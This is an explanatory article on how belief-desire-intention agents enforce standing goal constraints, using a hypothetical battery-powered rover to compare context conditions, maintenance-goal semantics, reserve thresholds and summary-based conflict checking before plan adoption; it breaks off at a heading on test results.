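# Keeping BDI agents within their standing goals: checking plans before execution and monitoring them at runtime

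## How a BDI agent chooses and carries out plans

A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent is a program that pursues goals by picking plans from a library and carrying them out one step at a time. Its beliefs are its stored information about the world. Its desires are the goals it might pursue, and its intentions are the goals it has committed to, together with the partly executed plans for reaching them. Programmers usually write the plans in advance (Agiollo and Omicini, 2025, *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents*), and the agent chooses among them as it runs.

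Most of an agent's goals are tasks to complete, such as fetching a wrench or landing an aircraft. Others are standing goal constraints, which are conditions the agent must keep true, or restore, whatever else it is doing. For example, a robot should not run out of power during any errand. An agent can enforce a standing goal constraint in two broad ways. It can check a plan for conflicts with the condition before adopting the plan, or it can start the plan and monitor its execution, blocking or correcting any step that would break the condition. How well either works depends on when the agent makes its choices and what information it uses to make them.

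The BDI model began in philosophy. *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (Bratman, 1987) treated intentions as elements of partial plans, which shape what a person goes on to think about. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) used that account to outline a software architecture. In the paper's example, someone who plans to attend a meeting can concentrate on how to get there and ignore options that would make her miss it. *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI Architecture* (Rao and Georgeff, 1991) supplied a formal logic in which intention has equal status with belief. By then, *Reactive Reasoning and Planning* (Georgeff and Lansky, 1987) had already described the Procedural Reasoning System (PRS), which controlled a mobile robot called Flakey at the research institute SRI International. In the paper's space station scenario, the robot is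 fetching a wrench when it notices a malfunction light, deals with the fault, and then goes back to the wrench.

Why should a program need intentions at all? Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents*, argue from the fact that the world changes while the program is running. Decision theory would have the agent recompute its best choice after every change, which takes time, and the world may change again meanwhile. An ordinary computer program goes to the other extreme and runs to the end without reassessing anything. An intention is a compromise: a stored record of the current choice, which the agent reconsiders only when something significant happens. In the air-traffic system that Rao and Georgeff describe, the agent that sequences arriving aircraft keeps to its landing order until it believes either that all the aircraft have landed or that the next one cannot make its assigned time. A shift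 in the wind does not by itself reopen the question. (The mental vocabulary need not mean much here. A belief, they point out, can be a variable or a row in a database.)

That economy is useful, and it is also where the trouble with standing goals starts.

### The battery rover

A hypothetical rover drives along a straight track. Its battery holds 40 units, and driving one cell uses one unit. A recharge action at the depot fills the battery, but driving past without stopping adds no charge. Site A is 12 cells to one side of the depot, and Site B is 15 cells to the other. The rover's standing goal is never to be out of power away from the depot.

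A round trip to A uses 24 units and a round trip to B uses 30, so the rover can make either on a full battery, but not both, which would use 54. Driving straight from A to B does not help, because that drive is 27 cells long. A rover that leaves the depot full and visits A first will have used 39 units when it reaches B, leaving it 1 unit to cover the 15 cells back to the depot.

### One pass of the reasoning cycle

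AgentSpeak(L) is an abstract language for BDI agents that Anand Rao introduced, and Jason is a widely used platform that runs an extended variant of it. A plan in either has a trigger, a context condition and a body. A small plan library for the rover might look like this:

```
+!sample(S) : distance(depot,S,D) & battery(P) & P >= 2*D
    <- !reach(S); collect(S); !reach(depot); recharge.

+!reach(X)
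    <- drive(X).

+!reach(X) : not at(depot)
    <- drive(depot); recharge; drive(X).
```

The trigger comes before the colon, the context condition after it, and the body after the arrow. An exclamation mark denotes a goal to achieve, and capital letters are variables. The first plan applies when the agent acquires the goal of sampling some site S and believes that the battery holds at least twice the distance from the depot to S. In the body, the agent reaches the site, collects the sample, returns to the depot and recharges. Reaching the site and returning to the depot are subgoals, for which the agent must find further plans. Collecting the sample and recharging are actions that it performs directly.

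Suppose the rover is at the depot with a full battery and an operator requests a sample from A. One pass of the cycle then goes as follows.

1. The interpreter takes one event from its queue, here the new goal `sample(A)`. Events also come from perceived changes in the environment and from subgoals inside plans already under way.
2. It gathers the relevant plans, meaning those whose trigger matches the event once the variables have suitable values. Only the first plan matches, with S = A.
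3. It narrows these to the applicable plans, whose context conditions follow from the agent's current beliefs. If R is the set of relevant plans and B the set of beliefs, the applicable plans are { pφ | p ∈ R and B ⊨ ctxt(p)φ }, where φ assigns values to variables and ⊨ means "has as a logical consequence". Here D is 12 and P is 40, and 40 is at least 24, so the plan passes.
4. It selects one applicable plan. By default, according to the tutorial for Jason, this is the first one whose context condition holds.
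5. It adopts the selected plan, which thereby becomes part of an intention. A request from outside starts a new intention. A plan for a subgoal goes on top of the stack of plans in the intention that posted the subgoal, so that its steps run before the remainder of the plan underneath.
6. It picks an intention and executes one element of the topmost plan. The first element here is the subgoal `reach(A)`, so all that happens is that a new event joins the queue. The rover has not moved yet.

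A plan can be relevant to a goal without being applicable. *Planning in BDI agents* (Meneguzzi and de Silva, 2013) gives an example plan library in which an agent can travel to the office by car, by bicycle or on foot. All three plans are relevant to the goal of travelling. If the agent believes that it has a car and holds no belief about a bicycle, the driving plan is applicable, as is the walking plan, which has no condition, but the cycling plan is not.

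On a later pass, the interpreter takes up `reach(A)`, selects the direct plan and issues `drive(A)`. Jason suspends the intention until the action's result comes back. If the action fails, the interpreter posts an event that can trigger a recovery plan. *Semantics for the Jason Variant of AgentSpeak* (Bordini and Hübner, 2010) formally defines the rules for handling such failures.

*Failure Handling in BDI Plans via Runtime Enforcement* (Ferrando and Cardoso, 2023) lists ten steps in Jason's full cycle; the ones left out above handle messages, the results of actions, and finished plans. None of the ten compares a candidate plan with the intentions already in progress. Bratman and colleagues' 1988 architecture did make this comparison, using a compatibility filter before deliberation so that the agent would not normally consider an option that clashed with its existing plans. They wanted the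 filter to take much less computation than deliberation, and accepted that it might therefore be "leaky", letting some incompatible options through, or "clogged", blocking some harmless ones. A Jason programmer who wants a filter has to build it, either into the context conditions or by replacing the default plan selection.

### One test, at the start

The context condition `P >= 2*D` tests the agent's beliefs at one moment, so it does not guarantee that the rover will get home. According to Ferrando and Cardoso, the interpreter checks the condition only before the plan starts executing and does not check it again while the plan runs.

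Suppose the rover sets out for B with 40 units, and rocks on the track force a detour that adds six cells each way. The outward drive now uses 21 units, leaving 19 for a return that also needs 21. The plan's context condition was true at the depot, where the agent believed the trip would take 30 units, and the cycle doesn't test it again on the way out. The subgoal `reach(depot)` does make the agent search for plans again and test their context conditions, but by then the rover is at B. No plan can cover 21 cells on 19 units, so the rover stops two cells short of the depot.

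The rover can also strand itself when its beliefs are accurate and the track is clear, because a BDI agent usually has several intentions at once. Jason's documentation compares them to threads. By default, the interpreter runs them in rotation, executing one element of an intention's topmost plan on each turn.

Suppose that requests for both sites arrive while the rover is at the depot, and that each drive finishes before the next turn begins. On the first pass, the agent adopts the trip to A and posts the subgoal of reaching it. On the second, it considers the request for B, finds that its 40 units of charge meet the required minimum of 30, and adopts that trip too. Both context conditions were true when the interpreter tested them because the rover had not yet used any power. On the third pass, the rover drives to A, which leaves it with 28 units. If the next turn goes to the intention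 for B, the rover leaves A before collecting anything and arrives at B with 1 unit, even though each plan was fine on its own.

In Jason, a programmer can label a plan `atomic` so that no other intention runs until the plan has finished. This would save the rover here, because the rover would complete the trip to A and recharge before starting for B, but it would not solve the problem with the rocks. The label would also make every other intention wait, including any that the agent forms in response to a falling battery.

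### Goal-plan trees

A goal-plan tree makes an agent's choices easier to see. It shows the agent's goals, the alternative plans for each goal, and the subgoals inside each plan. The tree for the rover's trip to B looks like this.

```
goal: sample(B)
    plan: sampling trip
        subgoal: reach(B)
            plan: direct         drive(B)
            plan: via the depot  drive(depot), recharge, drive(B)
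        action: collect(B)
        subgoal: reach(depot)
            (the same two plans)
        action: recharge
```

Airiau's lecture slides, *BDI programming*, label the branches below a goal "OR" and those below a plan "AND", because a goal needs only one of its plans to succeed, while a plan succeeds only if everything inside it does. If one plan for a goal fails, another may still be available.

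The tree contained a plan that would have kept the rover from getting stranded in the run above. When the rover was at A with 28 units and the agent needed a plan for reaching B, both plans for `reach(B)` were applicable. The plan via the depot would have refilled the battery on the way, although the sample from A would still have been missing. The agent took the direct plan because it comes first in the library and the default selection rule does not depend on power.

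A tree covers one goal, so it does not show how the steps of two intentions may interleave. If the agent uses only the direct plans, each sampling trip takes four actions: drive out, collect, drive back and recharge. Two such trips can interleave in 70 ways, and the rover succeeds in only two of them, when it completes one trip, including the recharge, before starting the other. With four trips, there are more than 63 million possible orders. An agent therefore cannot rule out conflicts in advance by listing and inspecting every order, except in very small cases.

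### Always, eventually and until

A context condition in AgentSpeak can refer only to the agent's current beliefs. The rover's standing goal covers a stretch of time, so stating it precisely takes temporal operators, usually those of linear temporal logic (LTL). LTL evaluates formulas on a trace, the sequence of states that an execution produces. Here is the stranded run reduced to four states.

| State | Position | Battery |
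|---|---|---|
| 1 | depot | 40 |
| 2 | site A | 28 |
| 3 | site B | 1 |
| 4 | one cell from B, heading home | 0 |

"Always p" is true at a state if p holds there and at every later state. "Eventually p" is true if p holds there or at some later state. "p until q" is true if q holds there or later, and p holds at every state before q first does.

Starting from state 1, "eventually at B" is true because the rover is at B in state 3, and "always some charge in the battery" is false because the battery is empty in state 4. "Some charge until at B" is true because the battery has charge in states 1 and 2 and the rover is at B in state 3; later states don't affect it. The result can also depend on the starting state. "Eventually at A" is true from states 1 and 2 but false from state 3, if the trace ends where the table does. If the rover were still running, a fifth state could make "eventually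 at A" true from state 3, but no fifth state could make "always some charge" true from state 1.

De Silva, Meneguzzi and Logan, in *BDI Agent Architectures*, use these operators to classify goals. A goal to achieve something has the form "eventually p". A maintenance goal, the usual BDI form of a standing goal constraint, has the form "always p". In the rover's maintenance goal, p is "the battery is not empty, or the rover is at the depot".

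In 1987, Georgeff and Lansky gave PRS three operators on goals: `!p` for behaviour that ends with p true, `?p` for a successful test of p at the start, and `#p` for behaviour that keeps p true throughout. The basic AgentSpeak language has `!` and `?` but no goal type for keeping a condition true, though a programmer can still write plans that react to a low battery.

Even the right formula can become false well after the mistake. The rover violates its standing goal at state 4. On the way from A to B, it had passed the depot with 16 units in the battery and could have stopped to recharge. It could still have turned back during the next eight cells, with just enough charge to reach the depot from the eighth. At the ninth cell, it had 7 units left and was 9 cells from the depot, so it could no longer get back, but the condition p was still true.

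## What a standing goal requires of an agent

The formula "always p" separates the runs in which the rover keeps p true from those in which it does not, but it does not specify what the rover should do about p, or when. A programmer could say that a rover maintains its battery whether it turns back at half charge or calls for a tow once the battery is dead.

### Goals to reach and goals to keep

The symbols □, ◇ and U mean "always", "eventually" and "until". An achievement goal for p is written ◇p, and a maintenance goal is written □p. The agent can drop an achievement goal once p has been true, but a maintenance goal is never finished in this way.

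van Riemsdijk, Dastani and Winikoff (2008), in *Goals in Agent Systems*, sorted the goal types then in use into a taxonomy. Some goals concern actions, such as the goal to perform a task. Others concern states. Among these, an achievement goal refers to a single state, as does a query goal, which is the goal of coming to believe either p or its negation. A maintenance goal refers to many states. To cover all of them, they define a goal as a mental attitude that represents preferred courses of events, "that the agent has chosen to put effort into bringing about". The part about effort distinguishes a goal from a specification. A rover permanently plugged in at the depot satisfies □p, but nothing in its program need represent p or act on it.

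Braubach and Pokahr, in *Representing Long-Term and Interest BDI Goals*, object to the part about effort. They argue that an agent may have a goal it currently has no means of pursuing, and that when the goal is to avoid something, doing nothing may be the best course. The objection applies well to standing goals. When its battery is full, the rover doesn't need to do anything to maintain its charge, and when it is eight cells past the depot on the way to B, it mainly needs to avoid driving any further out. van Riemsdijk and colleagues can answer the point about waiting, because they count a suspended goal as one that the agent will take up as soon as it is needed. They have more difficulty with restraint, since they concede that keeping □p may mean refraining from some actions and that their framework does not easily represent the reasoning this takes.

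### Four readings of "maintain p"

| Reading | Formula or rule | Can p fail without breaking the goal? |
|---|---|---|
| Strict: p never fails | □p | No |
| Reactive: the agent restores p whenever it fails | □(¬p → ◇p) | Yes, any number of times |
| Proactive: the agent acts when it predicts that p will fail | If the agent believes p but predicts ¬p, it adopts a goal to prevent ¬p | Yes, if the prediction or the prevention fails |
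| Temporary: p holds until q happens | p U q | Only from the moment q happens |

The reactive formula is weak because it sets no deadline. A run can still satisfy it if a technician carries the stranded rover back to the depot a month later and charges it. No finite trace can violate the formula, since p could always become true again in the next state. The strict reading is a safety property, meaning that a violation occurs at a definite point and nothing later can undo it. Yadav and Sardina (2012), in *Reasoning about Agent Programs using ATL-like Logics*, observed that almost all BDI platforms, including Jason, JACK and Jadex, handled only the reactive kind of standing goal.

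The proactive reading is a rule for the agent's conduct, intended to achieve □p. Thangarajah, Harland and colleagues, in *On the Life-Cycle of BDI Agent Goals*, combine it with the reactive reading in one construct. Their maintenance goal contains a condition, a prediction mechanism and two achievement goals: one to restore the condition if the agent believes it has failed, and one to protect it if the agent predicts it will fail. Checking a whole plan in advance and looking ahead step by step are two ways of predicting. Harland, Thangarajah and Yorke-Smith (2022), in *Quantifying the Progress of Goals in Intelligent Agents*, use nearly the same construct and accept that it does not ensure that the condition holds continuously. The agent can predict only so far ahead, and its predictions can be wrong.

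Under the temporary reading, the choice of end event matters. In an example from Harland and colleagues, a Mars rover keeps its battery above 30% whenever it is away from base, until no high-priority science targets remain. Taken literally, this lets the rover stop monitoring its battery at the last target, when it still has to drive home. They mention arrival at the base as an alternative end event, which would keep the goal active during the drive.

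### When the agent adopts, pursues and drops a goal

In the 2008 framework, each goal has a set of rules. Each rule activates, suspends or drops the goal when the agent's beliefs meet a given condition. A newly adopted goal starts suspended and without a plan. Once it is active, the agent finds a plan for it, and if that plan finishes while the goal is still active, the agent finds another. The rules take priority over planning and execution, so the agent does not continue a plan for a goal that it should drop.

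Some rules apply while a plan is in progress and others only when there is none. In plain notation, the achievement goal with success condition s and failure condition f, and the reactive maintenance goal for p, look like this:

```
achieve(s, f)
    plan in progress:  s or f -> drop
    no plan:           s or f -> drop;  true -> activate

maintain(p)
    plan in progress:  (no rules)
    no plan:           not p -> activate;  p -> suspend
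```

The agent therefore starts on an achievement goal immediately and keeps trying until it believes s or f, even if a plan finishes without producing s. A perform goal ends when one of its plans completes successfully, and a query goal ends when the agent knows the answer. The maintenance goal stays suspended while the agent believes p and becomes active when the agent believes p is false. It has no rule for being dropped and none that apply while a plan is running, so an agent that has begun a repair finishes it even if p becomes true again halfway. This suits a rover, which would otherwise unplug itself as soon as its battery was one unit above the threshold.

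A programmer who wants the agent to restore p only until q can add a rule that drops the goal at q. (The formula given for this case, (□(¬p → ◇p)) U q, is stricter than intended. "Always" covers every later state, so unless q is true at the start, the duty to restore p outlasts q.)

The drawback is that the maintenance goal is suspended just when other intentions can cause it to be violated. While the rover at A still believes its battery is fine, the goal does not affect whether the rover sets off for B.

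Dastani, van Riemsdijk and Winikoff (2011) reversed this in *Rich Goal Types in Agent Programming*. Their basic maintenance goal is active while p is true, because it is meant to prevent a failure, and the agent suspends it if p fails anyway. They build more complicated types from this goal and a basic achievement goal. In one of their examples, a personal assistant program has to schedule a meeting and then keep the participants available until the meeting takes place. In another, the program must not book travel until someone has approved the budget.

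| Goal | Formula | What the agent pursues | When it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach p | ◇p | p | When it believes p |
| Keep p | □p | p, if it is not yet true; then keeping p | Never |
| Keep p until q | p U q | p, if it is not yet true; then keeping p | When it believes q |
| At some point r, start keeping p for good | ◇(r ∧ □p) | p and r together; then keeping p | Never |
| At some point r, start keeping p until q | ◇(r ∧ (p U q)) | p and r together; then keeping p | When it believes q |
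| Whenever r, keep p until q | □(r → (p U q)) | Keeping p, each time it believes both r and p | At q, but the goal remains for the next r |

The last type suits the rover. Let r be "away from the depot", p "some charge in the battery" and q "at the depot". The formula then requires the rover to have charge from each departure until its return. It also requires the rover to return. The maintenance goal "the battery is not empty, or the rover is at the depot" does not, because a rover could satisfy it forever by parking ten cells from the depot with a charged battery and never moving or using power again.

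Dastani and colleagues prove that an agent following their rules satisfies these formulas, but they assume that the two basic goals already work. For maintenance, they assume that once an agent adopts "keep p until q", it goes on believing p until it believes q. They justify this by citing earlier proposals that use lookahead to avoid violations. The proofs therefore show how to build complicated standing goals out of simple ones, but not how an agent keeps a simple one. Dastani and colleagues also set aside the case in which p is false at the start. An agent that adopts □p then first achieves p and afterwards keeps it, but the run has already violated □p.

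"Suspended" has another meaning in the life cycle that Harland and colleagues describe. Their maintenance goal has a separate monitoring state for when nothing needs repair. If the agent suspends the goal, it stops checking the condition and abandons any repair under way. Programmers who move between frameworks should check which meaning applies, because an agent with a suspended battery goal may or may not still be monitoring the battery.

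### Context conditions, norms and preferences

A context condition can state the same requirement as a maintenance goal, such as "the battery holds at least 24 units", but it belongs to one plan and applies only when the agent chooses that plan. A maintenance goal belongs to the agent, applies during every plan and can lead the agent to adopt plans specifically for that goal.

A norm comes from outside the agent. If an operator forbids driving after dark, the rule binds the rover even if nothing in its program represents the rule, and the rover cannot cancel it by dropping a goal. Promises to other agents are a related case. *Maintenance Commitments and Goals* (Telang, Singh and Yorke-Smith, 2014) treats a commitment to maintain something for another agent as separate from the agent's own goals. For example, a contractor may be committed to keeping a customer's engine working without having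 that as a goal. The journal article *Maintenance commitments* gives conditions under which an agent's goals and commitments are provably coherent. An agent can also adopt a norm as a maintenance goal, and then has to decide what to do if it cannot comply or would do better by deliberately breaking the norm.

A preference ranks outcomes without ruling any of them out. A rover that only prefers a full battery might accept a flat one to get a valuable enough sample. Some goals fall in between, such as keeping about one metre from a wall, where 0.9 metres is fine and half a metre is worse. Harland and colleagues set these graded goals aside, and □p cannot express them, because a run either satisfies the formula or does not.

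### How much charge to keep in reserve

Suppose the programmer gives the rover a reactive goal whose condition is p itself (the battery is not empty, or the rover is at the depot). When p fails, the agent looks for a plan to recharge. Every such plan begins with a drive to the depot, but the rover has no charge left to get there. A reactive goal is useful only if the agent can restore the condition after it fails, as a personal assistant can when a participant drops out of a meeting.

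Wu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Intention Progression with Maintenance Goals*, therefore recommend a more "conservative" condition for reactive goals. Their example is a minimum battery level of 20%, chosen so that the agent can reach a charger from wherever it is when the level drops that far. This condition is a proxy for never running out of battery, and the agent can let the level fall below 20% because it still has time to recharge before the battery is empty.

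Whether 20% is enough depends on the distance. Let K be the battery's capacity, θ the threshold, and d the rover's distance from the depot when its charge falls to θ. If the rover uses one unit of charge per cell, it can reach the depot if θ ≥ d. With K = 40, a 20% threshold is 8 units, which is enough to return from up to 8 cells away.

The rover may be much farther away than that. If it left the depot with K units and now has θ, it has driven K − θ cells, so d can be as large as K − θ. The threshold is safe everywhere if θ is at least half the capacity, so that K − θ ≤ θ.

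| Threshold | Safe up to this distance | Farthest the rover can be when it reaches the threshold | Worst shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (20%) | 8 cells | 32 cells | 24 units |
| 12 (30%) | 12 cells | 28 cells | 16 units |
| 15 | 15 cells | 25 cells | 10 units |
| 20 (50%) | 20 cells | 20 cells | none |
| 24 (60%) | 24 cells | 16 cells | none |
| 30 (75%) | 30 cells | 10 cells | none |

Wu and colleagues used the 50% figure in their own experiments. Their simulated rover also had 40 units of charge and used one per move. It moved on a 20 by 20 grid with the depot in the centre, so no cell was more than 20 moves from the depot. The rover's reactive condition was a charge above 20.

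If the rover on the track never goes beyond Site B, 15 cells out, a threshold of 15 is enough. The threshold can be at most 24, because the rover arrives at B with 25 units and a threshold of 25 or more would send it home before it could collect anything. With a threshold of 30, it would not reach A.

Within that range, a higher threshold protects against more surprises. When rocks lengthened the trip to B to 21 cells each way, the rover would have reached a threshold of 15 on the way home, with 17 cells still to go. A threshold of 20 would have turned it round one cell short of B, with exactly enough charge to return. A threshold of half the capacity works here because the return trip uses no more charge than the trip out. It would fail if the return were uphill.

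All of this assumes that the agent notices the threshold as the rover crosses it. In the run from A to B, the rover left A with 28 units, and the agent treated the 27-cell drive as one action. If the agent tests its beliefs only between actions, every threshold from 1 to 27 triggers at B, where the rover has 1 unit left. Thresholds are therefore nearly useless when the agent cannot interrupt long actions. If the agent reacts ℓ cells late while driving away from the depot, the rover has θ − ℓ units left and needs d + ℓ to return, so the threshold must be at least d + 2ℓ.

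A fixed threshold is also wasteful close to the depot, where the rover would break off its work with 20 units in hand and two cells to drive. For their proactive agents, Wu and colleagues instead required the charge to exceed the number of moves back to the depot. This reserve grows and shrinks with distance, but it leaves no slack. (With a capacity of 41, a rover driving straight out would pass the test at 20 cells, with 21 units, and fail it at 21 cells, with 20 units, one too few to get home.)

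A threshold is only a stand-in, so crossing it does not necessarily cause harm. Harland and colleagues discuss a rover that lets its battery fall to 27%, below its 30% limit, to finish a last measurement before recharging. If 27% is still enough for the drive to the base, the rover has only used up some of its margin. An agent that stores the 30% limit without the reason for it cannot tell whether a dip below the limit is harmless or will leave the rover unable to reach the base.

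### When the battery sensor is wrong

The agent tests all these conditions against its beliefs, which can be false. The 2011 proofs are about a belief trace, the sequence of states as the agent believes them to be, so they apply to the battery itself only if those beliefs are accurate. Yadav and Sardina assume in their logic that every agent observes its whole environment, and acknowledge that this is a strong assumption in many settings.

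Suppose the rover's sensor registers only four of every five units used. The rover's threshold of 20 would be safe at any distance if the readings were right. An operator sends the rover straight out along the track past B.

| Moment | Distance from depot | Actual charge | Believed charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the depot | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Should turn back | 20 | 20 | 24 |
| Turns back | 25 | 15 | 20 |
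| Stops | 10 | 0 | 8 |

The rover's battery runs out ten cells short of the depot, while the rover still believes that it has 8 units left. If p means that the battery is not empty, "always p" has held throughout the rover's belief trace, even though it has just failed in the world.

A threshold of 24 would have saved the rover, because the reading reaches 24 at the twentieth cell. The agent could also have checked the sensor against the distance driven, since a battery that started at 40 cannot hold 20 after 25 cells at one unit each. A sensor that overstates consumption is less harmful, because sending the rover home early wastes time but does not strand it.

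If the sensor fails completely, the outcome can depend on how the programmer worded the condition. Dastani and colleagues use the closed-world assumption, under which anything absent from the agent's beliefs counts as false. If the agent deletes its last reading when the sensor fails, the condition `charge_ok` is then false and the rover heads for the depot, but the condition `not charge_low` is true and the rover drives on.

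## Checking a plan for conflicts before adopting it

With a reactive threshold, the rover acts only once its charge has fallen. An agent that can estimate how much charge a trip will use can compare that estimate with its battery level and its other commitments before it sets off. In *An Integrated Formal Framework for Reasoning about Goal Interactions*, Winikoff calls modern agent platforms "surprisingly naive" about such comparisons because most cannot detect that two goals interact, so an agent can interfere with itself by pursuing both.

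### The compatibility filter and its override

In the architecture of Bratman and colleagues, a compatibility filter checks new options from two sources. A means-end reasoner proposes ways to fill in plans the agent has already adopted, and an opportunity analyzer proposes responses to changes in the world, including threats. An option passes if it is consistent with the agent's existing plans, which means roughly that the agent could carry out the option and those plans together in a world where its beliefs are true.

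Applying this test in full could take as much computation as the filter is meant to save, so they suggest a simpler test. For example, a filter could reject only options that overlap in time and place with actions the agent already intends. This filter would stop the rover from starting its trip to B in the middle of its trip to A. But it would allow the two trips back to back without a recharge, because they do not overlap, and the rover would run out of power on the second.

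The agent makes its plans with incomplete information, so it must sometimes reconsider them. The architecture therefore includes a filter override, a set of conditions under which the agent considers an option even though the filter finds it incompatible with existing plans. When an option meets one of these conditions, the agent reopens the conflicting intention and deliberates between the two. It may still keep the old intention.

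In the paper's example, a repair robot called Rosie arrives with a new tube for a faulty video display and finds that someone has merely turned the contrast down. The override lets Rosie reconsider, which saves the new tube. In another version, the old tube turns out to be repairable. Repair is slightly better than replacement, but Rosie takes so long to work this out that it would have done better to fit the new tube. Bratman and colleagues call an agent cautious when it reconsiders and bold when it does not, and they argue that no design can make an agent cautious only when reconsidering is worthwhile. A more sensitive override catches more cases like the contrast knob but also wastes more time on cases like the repairable tube.

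Both the filter and the override should use a standing goal constraint. The agent is already committed to the constraint, so the filter should block a trip that would empty the battery. The constraint should also trigger the override, because driving back to the depot is incompatible with the current trip and the filter would otherwise discard that option. The override only ensures that the agent considers recharging, so if the rover must never run out of power, the programmer also has to make sure that the agent chooses to recharge when it deliberates.

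Conflicts are harder to detect when the agent has not yet worked out a plan in detail. Bratman and colleagues give the example of someone who plans to spend all her cash at lunch. This is inconsistent with a plan to pay cash for a book later, but not necessarily with a plan to buy the book, since she could use a credit card. BDI agents usually have incomplete plans like this because they choose the plans for their subgoals as late as possible. Before adopting a goal, an agent therefore needs to distinguish the resources it will use however it pursues the goal from those it might use.

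### Labelling the goal-plan tree

*Avoiding Resource Conflicts in Intelligent Agents* (Thangarajah, Winikoff and colleagues, 2002) made this separation for resources, and *Detecting & Avoiding Interference Between Goals in Intelligent Agents* (Thangarajah, Padgham and Winikoff, 2003) made it for conditions and effects. Both papers use summary information, which gathers the needs and effects of a whole goal-plan tree at its root. Clement and Durfee had earlier used such summaries to coordinate several agents with hierarchical plans.

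1. The programmer labels each plan with its preconditions, its in-conditions (the preconditions that must stay true while the plan runs), its effects and the resources it uses.
2. When the program is compiled, an algorithm passes the labels up the tree. A label is definite if it applies whichever plans the agent chooses, and possible if it applies only under some choices.
3. When a new goal arrives, the agent compares the summary at its root with the summaries of the goals it already holds.
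4. If it finds no conflict, it accepts the goal. If a different order of steps would avoid the conflict, it delays some of them. Otherwise, it can reject the goal.
5. While the goals are in progress, the agent watches for the conflicts it has flagged and tries to avoid them through its choice and ordering of plans.

The rules for passing labels up the tree differ for plans and goals because an agent carries out everything in a plan but needs only one plan for each goal.

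| Label | At a plan | At a goal |
|---|---|---|
| Definite effects | Its own effects and the definite effects of its subgoals | The effects that are definite in all its plans |
| Possible effects | Any other effects its subgoals may have | Any other effects its plans may have |
| Least resource use | Its own use plus the least use of each subgoal | The lowest figure among its plans |
| Most resource use | Its own use plus the most use of each subgoal | The highest figure among its plans |

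*Theoretical and Experimental Results on the Goal-Plan Tree Problem* (Shaw, Farwer and Bordini, 2008) calls the two resource figures the best case and the worst case.

Suppose the rover can collect a sample either by scooping up loose soil, which uses negligible power, or by drilling, which uses 10 units. The tree for Site A, excluding the recharge at the end, has these figures.

```
goal: sample(A)                  24 to 34
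    plan: sampling trip          24 to 34
        subgoal: reach(A)        12
        subgoal: collect(A)      0 to 10
            plan: scoop          0
            plan: drill          10
        subgoal: reach(depot)    12
```

### Comparing a new goal with the others

Let K be the available charge. If the minimum charges for all the goals, including the new one, add up to more than K, a conflict is certain. If the maximum charges add up to K or less, the goals fit whatever the agent chooses. Otherwise, a conflict is possible. Here are three pairs of goals for a rover with a 40-unit battery and no recharge. In the last two pairs, the rover also has to transmit its data, which takes 10 units.

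| Goals | Least total | Most total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (24) and B (30), scooping only | 54 | 54 | Certain conflict |
| A, scooping or drilling (24 to 34), and transmission (10) | 34 | 44 | Possible conflict |
| A, scooping only (24), and transmission (10) | 34 | 34 | No conflict |

The conflict in the middle row arises only if the rover drills. Once it has scooped up a sample, the range for A narrows to 24 and the conflict disappears.

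When a conflict is certain to occur, the agent's response should depend on the resource. A reusable resource, such as a communication channel, is free again once a plan has finished with it, whereas a consumable resource, such as energy, is used up. The 2002 algorithm by Thangarajah and colleagues looks for a better schedule only when the goals compete for a reusable resource, because changing the order of two trips does not reduce the energy they use.

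The rover's battery doesn't fit well as either a reusable or a consumable resource, because driving uses energy but a complete sampling trip ends with a recharge. If the programmer labels the battery as a reusable resource that each trip holds until it ends, the agent delays the trip to B until the rover has returned from A and recharged. The transmission would also have to wait, although the rover had enough charge for both the trip to A and the transmission. If the programmer labels the trips as using 24 and 30 units of a consumable resource, the transmission can go ahead, but the agent rejects the trip to B.

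Shaw and colleagues handle consumable resources with a running total. Their agent adds up the resource summaries of the goals it is pursuing, adopts a new goal only if there is enough of the resource for that goal as well, and subtracts a goal's summary when it achieves that goal. A rover that kept such a total would reject the trip to B at first, then accept it if the operator asked again after the recharge.

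### Protecting one step's result until another step has used it

Even with unlimited power, the rover could leave A before collecting its sample. The 2003 method prevents this by tracking causal links, in which one step produces a condition that a later step needs. Driving to A makes "at A" true, and collecting the sample requires it. From the rover's arrival until it has collected the sample, the agent holds back any step of another intention that would make "at A" false. In the stranded run, this would have delayed the drive to B.

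This check would not have kept the rover from being stranded. Once the rover has the sample, nothing more depends on its being at A, so the agent can send it straight to B without enough charge to get home. The agent also needs the resource check.

Summaries also omit timing. The definite effects of the trip to A include "away from the depot", although the rover ends the trip at the depot. Another goal that requires the rover to be at the depot therefore appears to conflict with the trip, and the agent has to examine the steps inside the tree to find that the goal could wait until the rover returns.

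In a companion paper, also from 2003, Thangarajah, Padgham and Winikoff used summaries to find plans with effects in common, so that the agent could carry out one plan for two goals. When goals can share steps, adding up their separate requirements overstates the total, so a conflict that seems certain may not be one. For example, if an operator requests two different samples from A, the separate minimums add up to 48 units, which is more than the battery holds, but a single drive out and back would serve both requests and use only 24.

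### Why a quick check leaves some cases undecided

To settle the "possible" cases before it starts, the agent would have to find out whether any choice of plans and order of steps achieves all its goals within the available resources. Shaw and colleagues call this the goal-plan tree problem and prove that it is NP-complete. This means a computer can check a proposed schedule quickly, but no known method finds one in polynomial time for every tree.

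Part of their proof turns logical formulas into trees. Take the formula

(a or b or c) and (not a or not b or c).

The tree has a subgoal for each bracket and a plan for each item in the bracket. The agent has one unit each of three resources, also called a, b and c. The plans for "a" and "not a" both use the single unit of a, so the agent cannot carry out both, just as a statement cannot be both true and false. The plan for "c" occurs under both subgoals, and carrying it out once achieves both, so the agent needs only one unit of c. This corresponds to making c true. In general, the agent can achieve the top goal exactly when some assignment of true and false makes the formula true. A fast method for checking whether the top goal of any goal-plan tree can be achieved would therefore also give a fast method for 3SAT, the problem of deciding whether a formula of this kind can be made true,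 which is a standard example of a hard problem.

Comparing summaries is much faster because they leave out which choices go together, but this can hide a conflict. Suppose the rover has one hour and 5 units of charge to spare. Scooping takes two hours and no charge, and drilling takes half an hour and 10 units, so the rover can't use either method. The summary for collecting gives half an hour to two hours and 0 to 10 units, so the agent finds only a possible conflict over time and a possible conflict over power, even though it cannot collect the sample at all.

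### How the check performed in tests

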